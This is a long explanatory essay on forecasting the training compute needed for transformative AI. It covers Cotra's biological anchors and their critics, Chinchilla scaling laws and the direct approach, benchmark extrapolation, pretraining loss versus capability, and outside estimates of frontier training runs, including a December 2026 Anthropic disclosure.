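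Developers can also shorten the horizon in several ways. A person can often judge a step before its final result is known, a model can imitate experts, and long projects can be divided into short pieces of reasoning. Some long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. It beat strong players because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

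A real training run would mix examples of different lengths, and the average length is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the examples last one second, the same fraction of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. With q = 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. With q = 0.2, it is 4.4 years, which raises the training compute about 150,000 times. Nobody has measured q for a task of this kind. An Epoch AI study, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, tentatively concludes that horizon length cannot be used in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI, because it is hard to measure and because techniques such as training on easy examples before hard ones reduce compute in ways the formula omits.

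The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), tries to narrow the range with data from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take people. AI systems were already completing tasks that take people hours, so he considers a horizon of seconds ruled out. He also thinks a horizon of years is unlikely, because people can split most projects into shorter parts. But METR measures what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples used in training. For her short-horizon anchor, she assumes that a model trained on short examples can do longer tasks, so the METR results are compatible with it.

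### The genome, a lifetime and evolution

For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of one to 32 years but assumes far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and she assumes one parameter per byte, which gives 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. By her formula, such a model needs about 30,000 times fewer examples than one with 3 × 10^14 parameters. Her median estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOPs.

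The reasoning behind the genome anchor is that evolution searched for compact genomes that could grow into large brains, and did not set each synapse separately. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design anything similar, since each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step. She also points out that a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size determined training compute, a mouse-like model that learns new video games would have needed only about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, or roughly $3 million, and nobody had built one by 2020. She finds the anchor more useful as a guess at how many of a large network's training examples need to be long.

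The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's speed by the time a person takes to reach peak productivity, which Cotra puts at about 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOPs

She then multiplies by about 1,000, because AI systems of the time needed far more experience than people do, and babies may start with useful knowledge that a model would have to learn. She also draws on a comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the human versions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture.

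That gives 10^27 FLOPs, which Cotra raises to 10^28 because no company had yet built a transformative model. Training DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10^23 FLOPs and cost around $1 million. Companies could have paid for much larger runs, and she reasons that they would have done so if those runs could have produced a transformative model. She therefore rules out totals below 10^23 and gives less weight to those between 10^23 and 10^27.

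*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* objects that this reasoning does not apply to an AI built on the brain's own learning methods. Companies cannot train an AI with an algorithm that nobody has discovered, so the lack of such an AI in 2020 is no evidence that training one would be expensive. At the price DeepSeek paid per operation, 10^24 FLOPs would cost about $1.4 million. Researchers would probably need several full runs to find settings that work, but even a hundred would cost less than $150 million.

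For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimates the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10^16 seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she puts at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOPs

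The total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in, as Nuño Sempere objected. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate this but made little progress. They then checked the total by converting the sunlight that reaches the Earth into FLOPs, and got upper limits of 2 × 10^40 with the energy efficiency of the human body and 6 × 10^40 with that of the brain. These limits look far too low. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOPs per joule, and at that rate about two centuries of sunlight would power 6 × 10^40 FLOPs. Unless Ahuja and Schmidt had good reason to count only a tiny part of the energy, their check does not support a figure below Cotra's.

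The medians and weights in Cotra's report are these:

| Anchor | Median, FLOPs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

Some summaries of Cotra's report differ from it. Cotra gives short horizons a weight of 20% and long horizons 15%, but Epoch AI swaps the two, and Alexander's figure of 10^45 for the evolution anchor does not match hers. The weights are Cotra's judgements, and she expects other people's to differ. She is more confident that the evolution anchor is high enough. AlphaStar used less computation than she attributes to one second of evolution, yet it could do far more than the first animals with neurons.

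### Whether biology is a guide to engineering

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, rejects the whole method. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a set of imaginary dialogues with forecasters, compares computation with energy. Nobody would conclude that a human-level AI must run on 20 watts because the brain does, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. People can see that this comparison is useless because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their FLOPs only seems better because people know less about how they use computation.

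Yudkowsky also argues that an estimate based on today's best method will probably be too high, because researchers look for methods that need less compute and rarely forget the ones they have found. Cotra does assume that better algorithms will steadily reduce the compute required. Yudkowsky replies that the builders of human-level AI will do something different from her procedure, rather than a more efficient version of it. His example was mixture-of-experts, though he doubted that it would lead anywhere. DeepSeek-V3 later used it to reduce its FLOPs.

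The energy comparison weakens the neural-network anchors less than it weakens the evolution anchor. Cotra takes the number of examples and the ratio of FLOPs to parameters from artificial networks, and only the size of the model from the brain. But a model with ten times the FLOPs also has ten times the parameters and needs more examples, so its training compute rises about 63 times. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, therefore makes training compute vary by a factor of more than ten million, before adding any uncertainty about the horizon.

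Alexander and a critic on the forum LessWrong disagreed in 2026 about whether the strangest anchors matter. Alexander argued that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the middle, so using it alone would hardly change the forecast. The critic compared this to an economist whose growth forecast includes the return of Christ at one extreme and the arrival of helpful aliens at the other. Even if the two cancelled out, the critic argued, a prime minister would have good reason to doubt the rest of the forecast. The critic saw similar reason to doubt an estimate that depends on the number of nematodes.

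Alexander is right that the weights balance around the medium-horizon anchor, with 35% on the anchors below it and 35% on the possibilities above it. But Cotra chose those weights, so their balance cannot confirm the central estimate. That estimate depends mostly on two guesses, that the model must be about the size of a brain and that its training examples must last for hours.

*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method while accepting most of the criticisms of it. If an expensive way of building human-level AI would work, then such AI should arrive by the time someone can afford it, and a cheaper way would only bring the date forward. On this reading, Yudkowsky's argument that the estimates are too high doesn't undermine the method. The latest date depends on the expensive way working, and Cotra gives an 80% chance that the compute in her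 long-horizon anchor or a lower one would be enough.

A large error in the estimated FLOPs also makes a smaller difference to the date when that much compute becomes available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that effective training compute, which includes the gain from better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. While that rate lasts, a thousandfold error in the estimate shifts the date by less than three years.

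### What the lifetime figure says about learning

If a brain needs only 10^24 FLOPs to learn what an adult knows, as Cotra's lifetime figure suggests, AI training may be very inefficient. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the difference at roughly 100,000 times. They assumed that OpenAI's GPT-6, then unreleased, would take 10^29 FLOPs to train and would be as capable as a person, so the factor is not a measurement of any model. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) makes the same comparison and adds another factor of 10^4 to 10^10 for learning better than a brain does, with better data and algorithms. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note.

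The evidence that AI systems need more data than people do is firmer. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra converts to about 3,000 years of non-stop reading, or 100 of the 32-year lifetimes she uses. By the rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, the training took only 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, a third of the lifetime figure. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on the equivalent of about 4,600 lifetimes of text with less than four lifetimes' worth of computation. These ratios show that a person does far more computation on each piece of information than a language model does. They do not compare equal abilities, because neither model matches an adult at everything.

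Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the same imbalance as a shortage of data. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, give the best model size and amount of training data for a given amount of compute. If they apply to brains, a human brain should learn from roughly 10,000 times more data than it receives in a lifetime. Forethought calls the brain "severely undertrained". A smaller brain with more experience would learn more from the same computation. An animal's lifespan limits its experience, but a developer with plenty of data can use a smaller model and more data, so 10^24 FLOPs may be more than the minimum needed to learn even what an adult knows.

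The size of this gap depends on what counts as data and as a parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses is one parameter, Cotra's formula gives a requirement of 2.7 × 10^14 examples. A lifetime contains a billion seconds, so this requirement is 270,000 times a lifetime's data at one example per second, and 27,000 times at ten per second, about the rate at which people can recognise images. Byrnes later estimated that what a brain has learned amounts to 100 gigabytes, which would fit in 10^11 parameters of one byte each. A model of that size would need only about 1,000 times as many one-second examples as a lifetime contains.

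## Training requirements extrapolated from scaling laws

Cotra based the size of her model on the brain. Other forecasters start from language models, whose predictions improve in a regular way as developers use more compute for training. They fit a curve to this improvement, choose a point on it that should correspond to human-level work, and find how much compute that point requires.

### Loss and perplexity

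Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is 1/4, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and if p is 1, the loss is zero. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over many tokens.

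Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, since most sentences can continue in more than one way.

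### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known formula for loss comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, they fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the lowest possible loss, which is set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The term with N is the loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the loss from limited training data. Both terms shrink towards zero as the model and its data grow.

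A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it, because training compute is about 6 × N × D. Raising either N or D by 1% costs 1% more compute, so the best division is the one where both increases would lower the loss equally:

0.34 × 406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7 / D^0.28

To keep the two sides equal as the budget C grows, D^0.28 must grow in step with N^0.34. Together with C = 6ND, this gives

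N ∝ C^(0.28/0.62) = C^0.45 and D ∝ C^(0.34/0.62) = C^0.55

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated these powers without the formula. They got 0.50 for both by picking the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, and 0.49 and 0.51 by fixing nine compute budgets and varying model size within each. These estimates led to the usual rule that a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant if the two exponents in the formula are equal. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio rises by about 25% for every tenfold increase in compute.

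In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so their shorter runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length. DeepMind tested the new rule with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher used about the same compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

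Chinchilla also shows what ten times the compute buys. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

With ten times the compute, divided equally, the model would have 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.0564 + 0.1182 ≈ 1.865

Perplexity drops from 6.9 to 6.5, with a floor of 5.4. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks by 29%. Halving that part takes about 90 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3 million times as much.

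Forecasts for human-level AI extend the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, where it is less reliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed the original data and found that the published constants fit them poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the runs it was fitted to well, but that its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in compute widens. Hoffmann and colleagues' own methods also give different budgets for a model with a trillion parameters. The best budget is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOPs by the method based on the lowest-loss runs and 5.7 × 10^26 by the formula.

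*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter.

### The direct approach

It is not obvious what work a model with a loss of 1.865 could do. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to relate loss to work, which Epoch AI calls the direct approach. They assume that if an expert judge cannot tell a model's work from a human professional's, the model is at least as competent as the professional. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example of a software repository that could equally have come from an expert programmer or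 an AI.

With enough text, a judge will be able to tell any imperfect model from a person, so Barnett and Besiroglu ask how many tokens the judge needs. They begin with an ideal judge who knows exactly how probable each token is for the human and for the model. Each token shifts the odds a little, and the average shift in their logarithm equals the model's loss minus the floor. The judge starts with even odds and stops at 90% confidence, when the odds are 9 to 1 either way. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. The judge will be wrong one time in ten, so the average evidence for the right answer at that point is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or 1.76.

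Real judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a "slowdown" factor, the number of times more text a person needs than the ideal judge:

tokens needed ≈ 1.76 × slowdown / (loss − 1.69)

Chinchilla's loss is 0.247 above the irreducible loss, so an ideal judge would need only about 7 tokens to recognise its text as machine-written. A person 53 times slower would need about 380 tokens, or nearly 300 words.

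The last step is to choose how long the imitation must hold up. For work that would transform the economy, people at Epoch AI gave estimates that average out to a range of 3,129 to 141,714 tokens, from a long article to a book. Their range for the slowdown is 10 to 289, with a midpoint of 53. Each range runs from the 15th to the 85th percentile. Rearranging the equation gives the required loss, and the Chinchilla formula then gives the compute. With the slowdown at its midpoint, the results are:

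| Tokens before the judge can tell | Loss above the floor | Training compute, FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 3,129 | 0.030 | 4 × 10^29 |
| 21,000 (midpoint) | 0.0045 | 10^35 |
| 141,714 | 0.0007 | 3 × 10^40 |

The midpoint is close to Cotra's 3 × 10^34 FLOPs for a brain-sized model with a medium horizon, but both estimates are so uncertain that the agreement means little. A tenfold increase in tokens requires about 3 million times the compute. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Cotra's anchors for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but combining the ends of their own two ranges gives estimates from under 10^25 to over 10^45 FLOPs.

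They think their uncertainty is easier to reduce, because experiments could measure the slowdown. They propose paying volunteers to decide quickly and accurately whether a person or a model wrote a text shown one word at a time. Researchers could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare the result with the compute that successful programs used.

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound because a system can be competent without resembling a person. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster may play moves that are easy to recognise as a machine's. To imitate people, a model must also learn their spelling mistakes and habits of style, which affect the loss but don't help it do the work. A model that can do the work without learning them needs less compute.

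However, the bound holds only if someone can carry out the training, and the midpoint estimate requires about 5 × 10^18 tokens. That is some 300,000 times what DeepSeek-V3 used, or over 400 million words for every person alive. People have not written that much text. Developers could repeat text or generate more with AI, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less than one pass through their data, so their formula does not cover repetition.

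The precision of the fit is another problem. The midpoint requires a loss within 0.0045 of the floor, but Hoffmann and colleagues give the floor only to the nearest 0.01. Small errors in the exponents also matter. When the budget is divided optimally, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.154. If the power were −0.17, the midpoint estimate would drop from 10^35 to about 10^34.

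Loss is also an imperfect guide to how easily the judge can identify a model. It measures how well the model predicts human text, but the judge reads text the model wrote. A model can give reasonable probabilities to everything people write and still occasionally produce something no person would. Such lapses may hardly affect the loss, but the judge would identify the model as soon as one appeared. The judge would then need fewer tokens than the equation suggests, and the estimated compute would be too low.

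Epoch AI later built an interactive forecast based on the direct approach, but cautions that its results are not the authors' overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

### Extrapolating benchmark scores

A simpler method is to plot test scores against training compute and extend the curve to a score that represents human-level ability. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, does this with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and uses 90% as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 FLOPs and 95% at 5.6 × 10^25, then levels off. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10^25 FLOPs, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 point beyond 10^27. Shukla concludes that scale alone will not lead to general intelligence.

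Shukla anchored the S-curve to two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOPs and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25, which are too few to test the curve's shape. Shukla takes the rate of improvement from the Chinchilla formula but uses 0.34, the exponent for parameters. The equivalent exponent for compute is about 0.15, which is outside the essay's uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42.

The 90% threshold is a larger problem. On the essay's chart, the best models of 2025 already scored about that high, yet Shukla does not regard them as generally intelligent. If a system can pass the test without being human-level, the compute needed to pass is not an estimate of what human-level AI needs.

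Scores on any test with a maximum will eventually level off, even if models keep improving. Epoch AI compared models on three mathematics tests of increasing difficulty. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on school problems but only 1% on a mock competition paper. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition paper and 27% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. A forecaster who looked only at the school problems in 2023 would have concluded that progress was about to stall.

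Epoch AI's capabilities index avoids this by combining 39 benchmarks of different difficulty. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so that hard tests can still separate models that all do well on easy ones. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points, GPT-5 has 150, and Claude Opus 4.1, the model at the upper end of Shukla's curve, has about 141. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has 162, about 12 points more than GPT-5 and over 20 more than Opus 4.1, both of which came out in August 2025.

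Compute can explain only part of that improvement. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has said most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOPs, although a reply argues that the largest probably used more. Shukla's curve is almost flat at ten times the compute of Opus 4.1. Shukla did expect further gains from better training methods and from computation while answering, but a curve fitted to older models no longer gives the compute required once methods change.

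Pretraining has not plateaued. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes this from OpenAI's loss figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

Benchmark scores can be extrapolated when the training method stays the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that, with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law predicts scores on several common benchmarks directly from training compute. This helps developers plan their next model, but it doesn't show what score would amount to human-level work.

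### Equal loss, different ability

Both the direct approach and Shukla's curve assume that a given loss corresponds to a given level of ability. Anthropic published evidence against this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

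oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists these figures, with scores from Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
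| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the Claude and OpenAI losses cannot be compared with each other or with Chinchilla's 1.94. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

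Epoch AI also ranks o3 above GPT-4.5, with about 144 points to about 136, so the ranking does not depend on Anthropic's index. On the mock competition paper, GPT-4o solved 6% of the problems, GPT-4.5 38% and o3 84%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22% when it answered directly and 58% when it could first reason at length, although its pretraining loss was the same.

Part of the explanation is that loss is an average over all tokens, most of which require no difficult reasoning. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on expert judgement, and a model raises the probability it gives the correct token in those cases from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0002. In the Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.072, over 300 times as much.

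A high loss does not prove that a model is weak, either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly.

Pachocki acknowledges that loss misses advances outside pretraining, but thinks the other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Neither gives a fixed conversion from loss to the finished model's ability. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the capability score rose by 10 points while the loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, a score of 149 would have required a loss of about 0.84, and therefore a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI reached 149 with o3 at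 almost the same loss as GPT-4o by spending more compute on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't include.

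## What the most capable systems have used

Most of the estimates based on brains or scaling laws are 10^28 FLOPs or higher. Every publicly known training run has used less than a tenth of that, although some of the resulting systems already do a good deal of skilled work.

### The public record

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, more than 1,500 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times.

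Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that took more than 10^25 FLOPs, which had 33 entries in mid-2025. These are some of its estimates, with GPT-3 added for comparison:

| Model | Year | Training compute, FLOPs | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
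| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, training time and xAI's statements |

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. The rest must have come from more chips, faster chips or better utilisation. Runs cannot keep getting longer, since a model that trains for years would be out of date before it was finished. If runs stop getting longer around 2027, growth will slow unless developers add chips faster.

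Growth has also been uneven. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the scaling of pretraining slowed for a time because companies had to wait for new data centres and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that a training run of 10^27 FLOPs would take at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all purposes.

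If the fivefold trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest training run would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOPs by November 2026. Epoch AI knows of no such run, but the companies most likely to have attempted one do not publish how much computation they use.

### How outsiders estimate an undisclosed total

Meta published the number of parameters and training tokens for Llama 3.1, so anyone can estimate its training computation at 6 FLOPs per parameter per token and expect to be right to within about a fifth. Most leading developers now keep those numbers secret, so outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence.

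One option is to start from the hardware. Suppose a company has a cluster of 100,000 H100s and releases a new model some months after switching it on. If the whole cluster trained the model for 90 days, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the total is

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOPs.

The company has probably not disclosed the training time, the number format or the utilisation. With 60 days and 30% utilisation, the total would be 1.5 × 10^26 operations. With 120 days, 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, it would be 10^27. Even someone who knows the exact number of chips can therefore misestimate the total by a factor of two or three.

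The number of chips is usually uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates it from electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Dividing this among the types of chip Nvidia was selling, based on the power each draws in a data centre, gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000. Both estimate the whole fleet, which also serves customers and runs experiments, so they give only an upper limit on the size of a single training run.

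Training compute can also be estimated from what a model cost to train. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the correction on his blog. At the price DeepSeek paid per operation, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOPs for this model, because "a few tens of millions" is vague and Anthropic's price per operation is unknown.

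When a developer discloses nothing useful about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that would match the undisclosed model's scores. To check the method, Epoch repeatedly left out a model with known compute and estimated its compute using the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.

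One of the largest errors in that check was for DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model from the company that made DeepSeek-V3. Its training used 10^24 FLOPs, but the method gave 4.6 × 10^24. The estimate was too high because DeepSeek got better scores out of each operation than the developers of the comparison models did. The method will overestimate training computation for any unusually efficient developer. Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also depend on how much computation they do while answering. Most of the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, so the method cannot be used for them.

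### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders had been overestimating the size of the company's training runs. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOPs, and many much less. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's article on pretraining loss from the same day also contains this statement.

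backslashN reports that McCandlish later clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. A figure for pretraining alone would be much less informative, because reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent improvement.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, pointed out that the post is about most Claude models of the year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He was replying to backslashN, who had first summarised the claim as one about Anthropic's frontier models. Anthropic also releases small and medium-sized models, so the claim could be true even if all the largest ones had used more than 10^26. Nesov thinks that the Mythos and Fable models probably did, and perhaps Opus 5.5. By this reading, the frontier models below 10^26 are mostly earlier versions of Opus.

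The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The newest scores 186 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179 for Fable 5.2, the company's highest-scoring released model.

A model can also need less training compute because it learned from the outputs of a larger model, a technique called distillation. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a Mythos model in this way. If so, the compute used to train Opus 4.8 would understate what it takes to reach the same ability from scratch, because someone had to train the Mythos model first.

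Before the disclosure, outside estimates for Mythos, which Anthropic first previewed in April 2026, ranged from about 5 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOPs. The higher figure assumes that Anthropic set aside 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, and ran 8-bit arithmetic on it for three months:

200,000 × (2 × 10^15) × (7.9 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOPs

Anthropic has not confirmed any of these inputs. McCandlish's statement counts against the reasoning but doesn't contradict the result, since Mythos may be one of the exceptions. Nesov had used the same kind of calculation to estimate about 3 × 10^26 FLOPs for the Opus 4 series, assuming the equivalent of 50,000 H100s and 8-bit arithmetic. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed 25,000 H100s and 16-bit arithmetic instead. Each change halves the total, so the new estimate is about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOPs.

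Nesov now considers a total of about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. Fable 5 and the Mythos preview have the same pretraining loss, 0.250, so they may well share a base model, in which case the figure would apply to both. Nesov has lowered a forecast for Anthropic's next, larger model from 6 × 10^27 to about 1.5 × 10^27. These estimates rested on so little evidence that one sentence from the company changed them by a factor of four.

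McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but admits that the company cannot see their data. If Anthropic is more efficient, outsiders are likely to overestimate its total training computation.

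机器之心 reports Kaplan's stronger claim that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOPs in one run. This is a forecast, and Anthropic's plans may not fit it if Nesov is right about the size of the next model.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOPs to define a frontier model. A law that relies on this threshold alone can fail to cover some of the most capable systems. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

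### The research behind the final run

A run of 10^26 FLOPs is small for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of their 8-bit speed, that many H100s could perform 10^26 FLOPs in about 29 hours. At the price DeepSeek paid per operation, the run would cost about $140–170 million, depending on which of DeepSeek's costs and operations one includes. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

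Much of the remaining compute serves customers. Much of it also goes to research: small experiments to find out which ideas work, synthetic data, failed runs, and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how research spending divides between this work and the final runs that produce released models:

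| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

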